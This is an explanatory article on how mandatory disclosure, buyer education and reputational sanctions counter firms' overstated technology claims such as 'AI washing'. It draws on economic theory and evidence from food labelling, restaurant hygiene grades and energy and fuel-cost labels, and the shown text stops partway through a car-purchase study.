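# Disclosure rules, buyer education and reputational sanctions against misleading technology claims

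## What is an overstated technology claim, and why do markets not correct it?

An overstated technology claim credits a product or firm with more technical ability than it has. A software company may advertise an accuracy that it never measured, or sell ordinary automation as artificial intelligence (AI). Exaggerating how much AI a firm uses, or what that AI can do, is usually called AI washing, after greenwashing, the practice of overstating a product's environmental merit. Such claims work because sellers know far more about their products than buyers do. Courts and regulators can punish outright lies, but much exaggeration falls short of lying, and some lies are never discovered. Three other remedies recur in food, energy, environmental, financial and technology markets: making firms disclose facts about their products, teaching buyers to judge claims, and damaging the reputations of firms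 whose misleading claims are exposed.

Competition often fails to correct overstated technology claims, even though honest firms have good reason to expose their rivals' exaggerations. Economists have studied why for half a century.

### Puffery, unsupported claims and fraud

Exaggerations differ in what they assert and in what the seller knows. Puffery is vague praise that the law does not treat as a factual claim. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) gives the example of products sold as "smart" or "intelligent" with no technical detail. The law mostly leaves such words alone because no test could prove them false.

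An unsupported claim is a testable statement made without evidence for it. Another of Elsayed's examples is a service advertised as fully autonomous with "99% accuracy" while people work behind the scenes. If the vendor never measured accuracy, the 99% figure lacks substantiation, which is the evidence a firm must have when it makes a factual claim, even if the figure turns out to be right.

Fraud also requires that the firm know its claim is false, or at least be reckless about whether it is true. A firm commits fraud when it sells a rules-based workflow, software that only follows if-then instructions written by people, as "AI-powered" while knowing that it contains no AI. Elsayed sorts claims by their content, not their legal status, and the same words can have a different legal status depending on what the firm knew. Calling this workflow "AI-powered" is fraud if the engineers had told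 the marketing department that it contained no AI, but merely unsupported if nobody had asked them.

Overstated claims are harder to distinguish from puffery when the technology is new. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing* describes a debate among legal scholars over how regulators should separate permissible corporate optimism from deceptive technical claims, especially when a firm's AI is still at an early or experimental stage. Many investor presentations fall somewhere between expressing a hope, such as "Our system will transform logistics," and making a statement that is either true or false, such as "Our system routes parcels without human help."

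The claims reach three audiences. Consumers see them on packaging. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) gives the example of "AI-assisted" computer mice whose AI amounts to a button that opens a chatbot. Business buyers hear them in sales pitches, and an employer or public agency often chooses a tool that its staff must use but have little say in choosing. Investors see them in company filings and fundraising. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has brought several cases against companies over AI claims made to investors, and The Regulatory Review warns that technical descriptions nobody can verify may deceive even sophisticated investors.

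### Credence goods

A buyer who is disappointed by a product can stop buying it and warn others. For many goods that is enough, because buyers can judge most of a chair's quality in the shop and a restaurant meal's once they have eaten it. It works less well for what Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called credence goods, which are products whose quality the buyer often cannot judge even after using them. Repairs are the standard example, since a driver whose car runs again does not know whether the mechanic had to replace the part.

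Field evidence reviewed in *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) shows that sellers do exploit this. In one Swiss experiment, a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. Tests of computer repair shops in Austria found robust evidence of fraud, mostly inflated working hours. Economists call this overcharging, which means billing for a more expensive service than the one delivered. Selling rules-based software at the price of AI fits that description well. In the standard model of these markets, overcharging disappears once customers can verify which service they received, which is a large part of the case for checking technology claims independently.

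Much technology resembles a credence good. A company that buys software to screen job applicants sees the shortlist but never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed. In their study of AI products as a market, *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) note that users often cannot verify a system's quality before or after use. Some attributes are even harder to detect. *Contesting fake news* (2025), a theoretical paper on product labels, adopts the term "label credence goods" for products with attributes that stay undetected even after consumption. Whether a gadget contains any AI at all is often such an attribute.

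Von Felten and colleagues tested this directly by giving 28 participants, mostly students in technical fields, the same unchanged wired office mouse for three rounds in varying order. In one round they presented it as an ordinary mouse. In another they told participants that machine learning would smooth jerky movements and speed up long ones, and they staged a connection to a forecasting model, including a small set-up error for realism. In the remaining round participants rested their left hand on a dummy sensor that supposedly read heart rate, blood oxygen and perspiration and adjusted the cursor to match.

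In a standard test of input devices, participants clicked on targets with 15 combinations of width and distance. They clicked 15 times per combination in each of the three rounds, for a total of 675 clicks per person. Under Fitts' law, a well-tested regularity of human movement, the time to hit a target rises with an index of difficulty, log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. The experimenters used both speed and accuracy to compute throughput in bits per second.

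| Measure | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1–7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Error rate | 9.00% | 8.21% | 8.97% |
| Usability rating (0–100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Expectations rose by about two points on a seven-point scale. Throughput, errors and the workload participants reported afterwards did not differ significantly. The usability rating fell in the biosensor round, but the drop was not significant under the appropriate statistical test. In interviews, many participants still credited the AI with smoother or faster movement. Several wondered whether practice explained the improvement, but nobody suspected deception, even when the interviewer raised the possibility.

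The interviews are the most relevant evidence here. Participants had used the product with and without its supposed AI in successive rounds, a better chance to compare than most customers get, and they did not discover that the AI was missing. The rise in expectations is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants were asked how they would perform compared with the other set-ups just after hearing that this one had an enhancement, which nearly dictates the answer. They also heard detailed technical stories, so the result applies more to specific false claims than to a bare "AI" label. With 28 participants, the study could detect a medium-sized effect on performance but could not rule out a small one, and nobody had to decide whether to pay more.

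### The lemons argument

When buyers cannot judge quality, honest sellers suffer as well as buyers. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, made this argument with used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car. Autor's (2004) lecture notes, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, give a numerical example. A good used car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and a lemon $1,000, while their owners would accept $1,600 and $800, so every sale would leave both sides better off. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so they will offer at most the average value of the cars on sale. If 40% are lemons, that average is 0.6 × $2,000 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $1,600, just enough to persuade owners of good cars to sell. If half are lemons, it is $1,500. Owners of good cars then keep them, buyers realise this, and only lemons are sold, for at most $1,000.

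The outcome is worse in Akerlof's own version, where nobody trades even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and owners sell whenever the price p exceeds their car's quality. The average quality on offer is then p/2. Buyers value quality 1.5 times as much as owners do, so they will pay 1.5 × p/2, or three quarters of p, which is less than p at any price.

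By the same reasoning, Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money buyers are cheated out of and the legitimate business that cheats drive away. A vendor that tests its software carefully has to pay for the testing, but if customers cannot tell its figures from invented ones, it can charge no more than a rival that invented them.

Akerlof's no-trade result is a limiting case, and technology markets still operate, helped by brands, warranties and repeat custom. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, explains why these protections are often too weak. Warranties tend to cover complete failure rather than degrees of performance, and even experienced customers find it hard to trace a bad outcome to a defect in the product. Both weaknesses matter for AI claims because the typical overstated product does work, but less well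 or by less advanced means than its seller promised.

### Why silence does not give bad products away

Good sellers can overcome the lemons problem by proving their quality. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that this alone should lead to full disclosure. In an example adapted from Autor, suppose that paintings are worth between nothing and $150,000 to buyers, spread evenly, and that a trustworthy appraisal is free. Buyers would pay the average, $75,000, for a painting of unknown value, so every owner with something better gets an appraisal. The remaining paintings are worth $37,500 on average, so the owners of the better half of those get appraisals too, and the average falls to $18,750. This continues until only the owner of the worst painting has nothing to gain from an appraisal. Buyers can then infer that a painting without one is worth nothing.

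Economists call the process unravelling. If it worked, compulsory disclosure would be a needless expense. Autor describes the result as roughly the inverse of the lemons principle, because good products drag down the price of bad ones. In his account, which outcome a market reaches depends on whether sellers can disclose credibly and cheaply.

Dranove and Jin list eight conditions behind the argument, and technology markets break several of them. One is that quality has a single dimension, but a translation program may be fast, cheap and unreliable. Another is that sellers know their own quality completely, which a firm with a new AI product may not. A third is that disclosure is free. When it costs money, only sellers above some threshold of quality find it worthwhile, so middling sellers stay silent along with bad ones. An entire industry can also stay silent, as cigarette makers did about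 long-term harm. Even those with less harmful products kept quiet, because disclosure by any of them would have reduced demand for all cigarettes.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers* (Fishman and Hagerty, 2003) drops the assumption that matters most for this subject, that customers understand what they read. In its model, only some customers can understand a disclosure. A good seller gains little by publishing test results to people who cannot tell a good result from a poor one, and if too few customers are informed, sellers may stay silent. A legal mandate then benefits the informed customers, harms the seller and leaves the uninformed customers no better or worse off. Fishman and Hagerty conclude that disclosure should be mandatory in markets where product information is relatively hard to understand. However, those are also the markets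 where the fewest people can use the disclosed information.

Customers must also draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory, where a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts for the early rounds of unravelling. Unravelling then stalled because many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, so staying quiet was sensible for those with bad news. Receivers remained too credulous unless they got repeated feedback, which buyers of credence goods rarely get. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, concluded that policymakers should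 help customers understand what silence means.

The theory is still too optimistic about real markets, because it assumes that sellers can withhold the truth but cannot misstate it. Actual sellers can say something false or too vague to check, or, as Erlei and colleagues observe of AI suppliers, quote favourable benchmarks and omit the limitations. Distrusting silence does not protect buyers from these tactics, because the seller is not silent.

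### The three tools and the law beneath them

Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to publish specified facts about a product or firm, whether or not they help sales. A firm can no longer stay silent about those facts, and a fixed format stops it from choosing a flattering way to measure them. Disclosure alone does not make the published facts true; that also requires verification, a check of a claim or disclosure by someone other than the firm that made it.

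Buyer education is public teaching, warnings or training meant to help consumers and business buyers judge claims. In Fishman and Hagerty's terms, it increases the share of buyers who are informed, which could make both voluntary and mandatory disclosure more useful.

A reputational sanction is the loss of customers, investment or trust that a firm suffers when its conduct becomes known, in addition to any fines and refunds. A regulator, journalist or rival can only publish the facts, and the size of the loss depends on how customers and investors react.

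The ordinary law of deception underlies these tools. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer-protection agency, can act against a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, and it need not prove intent. It also requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it, so a firm that invents an accuracy figure breaks the rule even if later tests confirm the figure. This helps the agency, which can ask for the firm's evidence instead of having to test the product itself. For investors, the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibit materially false or misleading statements, and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 bars deception in connection with the sale of securities. Neither consumer law nor securities law covers mere puffery.

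The usefulness of disclosure rules also depends largely on how well authorities enforce them, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Enforcement Affects Disclosure* (2022), which summarises a theoretical model. The post adds that strong enforcement increases companies' own desire for mandatory disclosure. This fits the lemons argument, because an honest firm gains from a rule that its rivals cannot satisfy with false disclosures.

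### When overstating pays

A simple condition shows how the tools fit together. It is an illustration with invented numbers and not an estimate from any market. A firm gains by overstating when

(1 − q)G > p(F + R)

where G is the gain from the claim if everyone believes it, q the share of buyers who discount it, p the chance of exposure, F the fine and R the reputational loss. Education raises q. Verified disclosure raises p, and perhaps q as well if buyers can read the results. Reputational sanctions raise R.

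Suppose G = 100, F = 200 and R = 300, and that initially one buyer in ten is sceptical and the chance of exposure is one in ten.

| Case | q | p | Gain, (1 − q)G | Expected penalty, p(F + R) | Does overstating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90 | 50 | Yes |
| More education | 0.3 | 0.1 | 70 | 50 | Yes |
| More verified disclosure | 0.1 | 0.15 | 90 | 75 | Yes |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.15 | 70 | 75 | No |

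Tripling the share of sceptical buyers does not deter the firm, and neither does raising the chance of exposure by half, but doing both narrowly does. Any one remedy would also work on these numbers if it were strong enough. Education alone would have to raise q above 0.5, and exposure alone would have to raise p above 0.18, not far from the 0.15 already considered. Reputation alone would need R above 700, more than double its starting value. This is because at p = 0.1 the firm counts only a tenth of any loss it would suffer if caught, a share that would rise with better detection.

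The fine also matters, and puffery carries none. With F = 0, the combined case in the last row gives an expected penalty of 0.15 × 300 = 45 against a gain of 70, so the firm keeps exaggerating. Vague claims may also be harder to expose, which lowers p further. A start-up with little money and no reputation is similarly hard to deter, because its F and R cannot exceed what it has to lose, whatever the law provides.

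## What has food labelling shown about mandatory disclosure?

Food labelling is a useful test of mandatory disclosure because laboratories can check the facts on a label and supermarkets record what shoppers buy afterwards. Under Fishman and Hagerty's argument, disclosure rules seem most necessary where the fewest buyers can use them. Several governments have tried to address this problem on food labels by replacing tables of figures with symbols and grades.

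### Chile's warning labels

In June 2016 Chile became the first country to require warning labels on the front of all packaged foods high in sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. The first limits for solid foods included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 kilocalories per 100 grams. A product carries one label for each limit it exceeds. Foods with no added sugar, sodium, fat, honey or syrup are exempt, so plain oats carry no label despite their calories. The law also banned selling labelled products in schools and advertising them to children under 14.

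Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied the effect of labelling on breakfast cereal, a category where products differ widely and shoppers often misjudge them. Walmart, which accounts for more than 40% of Chile's supermarket sales, supplied its checkout records from May 2015 to March 2018, and the researchers used its loyalty scheme to follow 524,000 regular customers. Of the 94 cereals in the data, 39 carried no label and 55 carried a calorie label. Twenty-one of those 55 also carried a sugar label.

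For each cereal, shop and eight-week period, the researchers estimated

log(q) = βₖL + γ log(p) + product-and-shop effect + period effect

where q is the quantity sold, p is the price, L is 1 for a labelled cereal and 0 otherwise, and βₖ is the gap between labelled and unlabelled cereals in period k, compared with the gap before the law. The product-and-shop effect removes lasting differences in popularity, and the period effect removes anything that moved all cereals together. The gap stayed close to zero before the law. Afterwards sales of labelled cereals fell by an average of 26% relative to unlabelled ones, with no sign of recovery by March 2018.

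That average combines two different responses. To learn what shoppers believed without labels, the researchers surveyed 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels in August 2019. Respondents estimated the sugar content of cereals fairly well (a correlation of 0.76 with the true values) but the calorie content poorly (0.26). The researchers then divided the labelled cereals into two groups by these beliefs. Demand for cereals that people wrongly thought were low in calories fell by about 40% relative to unlabelled cereals and stayed down. Demand for those that people already thought were high in calories fell slightly and recovered within six months. Dislike of the warning symbol alone cannot explain the difference, since both groups carried it.

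The 40% figure overstates the sales a typical labelled cereal lost, because shoppers who give up a labelled cereal usually buy an unlabelled one, which raises sales in the comparison group. If every lost sale went to an unlabelled rival of similar size, a 40% gap would mean that sales of labelled cereals fell by roughly 20% and sales of unlabelled ones rose by the same amount. The beliefs also come from Argentines, who are a reasonable stand-in for the Chileans whose purchases the researchers observed.

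### Reformulation and prices

Producers changed their recipes as well. Of the 55 cereals that exceeded the calorie limit in 2016, 13 had dropped below it by 2018, with eight of those right at the threshold. Of 27 cereals over the sugar limit, nine dropped below it, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams. This clustering, which economists call "bunching", suggests that firms were aiming more to avoid the label than to make a healthy product. Even so, average sugar content fell by 11.5% and average calorie content by 2.8%. Many firms replaced sugar with sweeteners such as maltitol and stevia, and managers at the two largest cereal companies told the researchers that they did not want customers to notice any difference.

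Unlabelled cereals became 5.5% more expensive relative to labelled ones, because demand had shifted towards them, which let firms charge more, and because sugar substitutes cost more than sugar. Barahona and his co-authors estimate that reformulation added 2.8 cents per 100 grams to production costs, or 4.4% of the average price. They also cite a 2022 study by Pachali and colleagues, which concluded instead that labelled cereals became more expensive because the labels made products less alike and so weakened competition.

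*Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to the whole supermarket and found very limited price effects across categories. Sugar bought per dollar fell by 9%, from 27.3 to 24.9 grams, and calories per dollar fell by 6%. Shoppers switched between products within a category, such as from one cereal to another, but hardly at all between categories, such as from cereal to eggs.

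The response also varied a great deal between products. Labelled soft drinks lost only about 10% relative to unlabelled ones, compared with 26% for cereal. Most people already know which drinks are sugary. In the Argentine survey, beliefs about sugar in soft drinks had a correlation of 0.94 with the truth. Producers reformulated virtually all the yogurts that exceeded the limits but only 5% of the cookies, because cheap sweeteners can't replace the bulk that sugar gives a cookie. Using the same limits for all solid foods also made many labels uninformative, because about 59% of spending went to categories in which virtually every product had a label or virtually none did.

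The 9% and 6% falls are weaker evidence than the cereal comparison. They come from comparing purchases before and after a law that applied to the whole country at once, so there was no unaffected group to show what would have happened without it. The advertising restrictions may have caused part of the falls.

### What the labels were worth

To estimate the value of the labels to consumers, Barahona and colleagues built a model of shoppers and firms. In simplified form, a shopper's benefit from a cereal is

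u = δ − αp − φw

where δ is the pleasure of eating it, p its price, w its sugar and calorie content, and α and φ the weights the shopper puts on money and health. Shoppers do not know w, so they choose according to what they expect it to be. A label tells them that w is above the limit, and the absence of one tells them that it is below, which changes their expectations most when they had believed the opposite.

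For producers, each cereal has a cheapest recipe with content ν, and changing the content to w adds a cost of λ(w − ν)². A firm reformulates if the sales it gains by avoiding the label outweigh that cost. Because the cost rises with the square of the change, firms mostly reformulate products that start just above the limit, and they change them only as much as needed to avoid the label.

The researchers then added the responses one at a time:

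| Responses included | Consumer gain per person per year |
|---|---|
| Shoppers react to labels | $0.27 |
| Firms also adjust prices | $0.25 |
| Firms also reformulate | $0.46 |

The final gain to consumers equals 1.8% of spending on cereal, and nearly half of it depends on reformulation. That is only 8% of what consumers would gain if they knew the exact contents of every product. Average profits barely changed, but some firms lost more than 20% of their profits, mainly those whose products people had wrongly thought were healthy.

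These values depend on assumptions that favour reformulation. The model holds taste constant and treats the replacement ingredients as harmless. If a sweetener proved unhealthy, some of the gain would disappear.

In the model, labels inform shoppers most when the sugar limit is 16.5 grams per 100 grams, so a regulator who considered only shoppers would choose that limit. If firms can also reformulate their products, the best limit is 8.5 grams, which increases the consumer gain by 20%.

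Barahona and his co-authors also compared the best possible sugar label with the best possible sugar tax. The tax reduced sugar intake by 31% more, but the gain to consumers was 29.5% smaller. A label changes only the choices of people who were mistaken, while a tax also takes money from people who knew what they were eating. The tax can still be the better policy if people eat too much sugar through lack of self-control, or if their illnesses impose costs on others, because information solves neither problem. The ranking also depends on how well the government spends the tax revenue. Buyers of overstated technology are mostly misinformed rather than weak-willed, so the comparison is fairly encouraging for disclosure.

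### Why other labels appear to do less

Calorie counts on menus and packages look much less effective than Chile's warnings. Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025), in *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, reviewed the evidence for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. In 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants, calorie labels reduced the energy people selected by 1.8%, or 11 kilocalories from a 600-kilocalorie meal. The reviewers have high confidence in that result but little confidence in a larger estimate, a 5.9% fall in the energy people consumed, because it comes from eight studies, most of them short laboratory experiments.

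Much of the contrast with Chile comes from the researchers measuring different things. The 26% and 40% figures describe switching between cereals, and the new cereal also contains calories. In the Chilean model, switching alone reduced calories from cereal by 0.6%, less than the Cochrane estimate for meals, although it reduced sugar by 6.8%. The Cochrane review also did not assess manufacturers' responses, which accounted for nearly half the benefit in Chile.

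Producers can respond to labelling far more than consumers do. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2018) combined results from 60 studies. Labelling reduced consumers' energy intake by 6.6%, while manufacturers cut the artificial trans fat in their products by 64%. But the trans-fat estimate rests on only three studies, and trans fat was unusually easy to reduce because manufacturers had substitutes and doctors and city governments were campaigning against it at about the same time. Manufacturers cut sodium, which is harder to replace, by 8.9%, an estimate based on four studies.

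Researchers disagree about how much a label's design matters. According to FoodNavigator-USA's *Study* (2019), a trade-press report, the meta-analysis by Shangguan and colleagues found no consistent difference between label types, or between voluntary and mandatory labels. Later reviews did find differences. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, which pooled 134 studies, found that nutrient warnings multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.6, compared with 1.5 for traffic-light labels. Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan (2023), in *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, reviewed 39 articles and concluded that labels with an intuitive meaning led firms to reformulate, whereas bare numbers did not. They also found larger and more consistent effects from mandatory rules. Timing may explain part of the disagreement,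 because Shangguan and colleagues searched for studies in 2014, two years before Chile introduced its warnings.

It is less clear how long the effects last. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity*, a modelling study for England, assumes that warning labels would cut the energy people buy from packaged food by 12.9%. It also assumes that the effect would never fade, for lack of evidence either way. Chile's overall reduction persisted for nearly two years, but purchases of cereals that people already knew were high in calories recovered quickly, so a permanent effect is doubtful for familiar products.

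### The Los Angeles restaurant grades

A restaurant hygiene grade is even simpler, because it is a single letter in the window. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county had inspected restaurants for years, and within a month of the broadcast it voted to make them display the results to customers at the door.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie used inspection records, tax data on revenue and hospital admissions to study restaurant hygiene grade cards, which were introduced in January 1998. They found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Revenue had previously been unrelated to hygiene, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Higher scores could have reflected more lenient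 inspectors, so Jin and Leslie used the fall in illness to show that hygiene had improved.

Restaurants in some cities in the county could choose whether to display their grade cards, because those cities were slow to make display compulsory. Jin and Leslie found only small differences between compulsory and voluntary display. The unravelling argument predicts this result when an official inspector supplies a credible grade, although restaurants may simply have expected display to become compulsory.

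Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that nearly 30 jurisdictions have adopted restaurant grades since the study appeared. In 61% of the policy debates they identified, someone cited the fall in illness. They had been designing a grading trial for Seattle and wondered why an effect so easy to see in Los Angeles would be so hard to detect in Seattle. They reproduced the original result, then extended the hospital data from five years to cover 1983 to 2009.

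The longer record showed a severe salmonella outbreak in Southern California, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one large egg ranch. The outbreak peaked around 1994, and illness was already falling when Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades in 1998. That year, reported salmonella cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles but by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. The original comparison group was the rest of California, including the north, which largely escaped the outbreak. When Ho and colleagues applied the original model to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, they found the same apparent effect.

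They also found a flaw in Jin and Leslie's model, which compared foodborne illness with other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, to account for general changes in hospital admissions. The model let the two kinds of illness follow separate trends in Los Angeles but forced them to share one trend elsewhere. In fact, foodborne admissions were falling and other digestive admissions were rising. The table gives the changes in log admissions after the grades began, with the rest of Southern California as the comparison group. Small changes in logs are close to percentage changes.

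| Model | Foodborne, Los Angeles | Foodborne, comparison | Other digestive, Los Angeles | Other digestive, comparison | Estimated effect of grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (shared trend) | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.09 | −0.05 | −0.28 |
| Corrected (separate trends) | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The estimated effect is the difference between Los Angeles and the comparison group in foodborne illness, minus the same difference in other digestive disorders. The original model gives (−0.20 + 0.05) − (0.09 + 0.05), or about −0.28 allowing for rounding. When the model allows separate trends, the effect disappears.

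In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the difference between Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California was insignificant, and suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties.

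Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that such a spillover would have had to cover ten counties and appear at full strength within three months. Jin and Leslie's own data make that hard to believe. In the first quarter of 1998, inspectors had not yet issued cards to most Los Angeles restaurants, so about 85% of restaurant-days passed without one.

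The critics' case depends partly on their choices. When Ho and colleagues kept the rest of California as the comparison group and used the original list of diseases, the corrected model still showed a fall in illness, though a smaller one. The fall was no longer statistically significant once they added campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that the original study left out. But the outbreak makes northern California a poor comparison, and a randomised trial also supports the critics. Seattle and King County introduced grades in different areas at different times, in random order. The trial had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall in illness and found no health benefit, though it could have missed a smaller one.

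Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. Customers may well have responded to the grades, but without the hospital result, it is again unclear whether the higher scores meant cleaner kitchens.

### Does mandated disclosure generally fail?

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued that mandated disclosure usually fails. In their view, people face far more disclosures than they can read, lack the knowledge to use many of them and often do not want to make the decisions that disclosure is supposed to improve. Ho and colleagues recount that the pair called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure" but at one point described the Los Angeles restaurant hygiene grades as an effective "emblem of simplification". By 2014 the pair were also sceptical of the 20% figure.

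The reanalysis therefore strengthens their case by removing its best-known exception. Chile is a better exception, though a modest one. Shoppers there only had to notice a symbol, and the purchase data show that many did. Reformulation also weakens the argument that disclosure fails because people ignore it. A shopper who never looks at labels still eats less sugar if the maker of her usual cereal cuts the sugar in it. Fishman and Hagerty's conclusion that mandatory disclosure leaves uninformed customers no better off need not hold when firms can improve the product.

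In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil defended what they called targeted transparency, without claiming that every mandate works. They argued that disclosure succeeds when buyers receive simple, relevant facts at the moment they choose, and when sellers notice the change in buyers' behaviour and respond. The Los Angeles grades were their model case, so the reanalysis weakens their argument. Chile fits their account well, since sales data show that shoppers responded, and firms then changed their recipes.

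The weakness of this defence is that its supporters can blame almost any failure on poor design. The Chilean evidence allows a more specific prediction, that even a simple label will do little where buyers already know the facts or where firms cannot cheaply change the product. It does not show that long contracts and consent forms, which are among the disclosures Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticise most, are effective.

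### From nutrients to technical abilities

Competent laboratories that test the same cereal for sugar should get nearly the same answer. Measurements of some technical properties, such as a refrigerator's electricity use or a car's fuel consumption, are similarly consistent, and regulators have put both on labels. The accuracy of software that screens job applicants, however, depends on which applicants the vendor tests it on and who decides which of them were suitable. If a rule required an accuracy figure but did not fix those choices, each vendor could make whichever choices gave the highest figure.

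A fixed test would make the figures comparable, but firms would then design their products to score well on it, as Chile's cereal makers changed their recipes to get under the threshold. A cereal that drops from 360 to 349 kilocalories does contain fewer calories, but software tuned to a published test may score better without doing a customer's work any better. An update can also change how the software performs after it has been tested.

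Technology does meet one of the conditions under which labels worked best, because buyers are often wrong about what they are getting, as the participants in von Felten and colleagues' mouse experiment were. They would have learned something from a label disclosing that the mouse contained no AI, just as shoppers would from a calorie warning on a cereal they thought was healthy. Such a label would also state a fact about what the product contains. An inspector with access to the code and the company's operations could check whether a product uses machine learning, or whether people secretly do the work, provided the rule defined its terms.

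Grading how well a product performs often requires more judgement than measuring the sugar in food, and in that respect is more like inspecting a kitchen. Average hygiene scores in Los Angeles rose from about 75 to 90 between 1996 and 1998, but researchers still do not know how much of the rise came from cleaner kitchens and how much from more generous marking.

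## What have environmental labels and rules on green claims shown?

Energy labels give a clearer test than restaurant grades of whether accurate information changes what people buy, because laboratories can measure electricity use consistently. Governments have also published factories' pollution figures and restricted the green claims firms may make in advertising. These policies help separate the effect of giving people information from the effect of making sure it is true.

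### Energy labels with local costs

US law requires a yellow EnergyGuide label on major appliances. Manufacturers send their figures to the Federal Trade Commission, which sets the label's layout but does not approve each label. The most prominent number is an estimated yearly energy cost, which assumes national average electricity prices and usage.

The national average running cost on an energy label can be correct and still mislead most buyers. A mid-sized room air conditioner of medium efficiency costs about $28 a year to run in Washington State and $316 in Florida, according to *Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?* (Davis and Metcalf, 2014). A national label based on the paper's figures for average price and usage would show about $157 in both states.

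Davis and Metcalf ran an online experiment with 2,440 adults from a nationally representative panel. Each participant made three hypothetical purchases, choosing each time between three air conditioners that differed only in price and energy cost. Chance determined whether a participant saw labels with national costs or labels with costs for their own state. The researchers then judged the choices by

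lifetime cost = P + E/r

where P is the purchase price, E is the yearly energy cost in the participant's state, and r converts 12 years of energy bills into a single sum. Participants' own choices implied an r of 0.174, equivalent to discounting future costs by 13.7% a year.

People who saw state labels paid $3.44 more for their air conditioners on average and $2.36 less a year for energy. Their lifetime cost was therefore about $10.12 lower (2.36/r − 3.44, where r = 0.174 converts annual energy savings to lifetime savings). Other plausible values of r give savings of between $7 and $16.

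The average efficiency of the chosen models hardly changed, and most of the gain came from better matching models to local running costs. In states where air conditioners are cheap to run, participants stopped paying for efficiency they would rarely use, and saved nearly $7. In states where they are expensive to run, participants chose more efficient models and saved $23. With 4.4 million room air conditioners sold each year, Davis and Metcalf estimate a total saving of $44.5 million for each year's sales, which they consider more than state labels would cost.

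The labels improved participants' choices even though participants barely understood them. Immediately afterwards, only 17% of those shown state prices knew they had seen them, and more than half of all participants were unsure. Only a fifth knew how their state's electricity prices compared with the national average. The existing label carries a warning that costs depend on local rates and use, but few buyers could adjust the figure accordingly. Buyers act on the large number on the label, so the assumptions used to calculate it matter more than any explanation printed underneath.

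No money was at stake in the experiment, and participants had no brands, sizes or colours to distract them from the label. Real sales data offer some support for its result. In 2009, central air conditioners with the Energy Star mark, a government-backed sign of efficiency, had a slightly smaller share of sales in states with higher running costs (a correlation of −0.23). Income may explain part of this, because in cooler states mostly richer households buy air conditioning. The sales data still suggest that national labels fail to direct efficient models to the places where they save most, but cannot show how much local labels would help.

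### Fuel costs and car purchases

*Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?* (Allcott and Knittel, 2017) tested fuel-cost information on people who were about to spend their own money on a car. In the first experiment, research assistants approached customers at seven Ford dealerships between December 2012 and April 2014. A tablet computer randomly assigned customers to a treatment or control group and showed the treatment group the yearly and lifetime fuel costs of the cars they were considering, based on their own mileage and the fuel price they expected. To make the amounts easier to picture, it compared a lifetime saving of $8,689 with the cost of 8.7 tickets to Hawaii.

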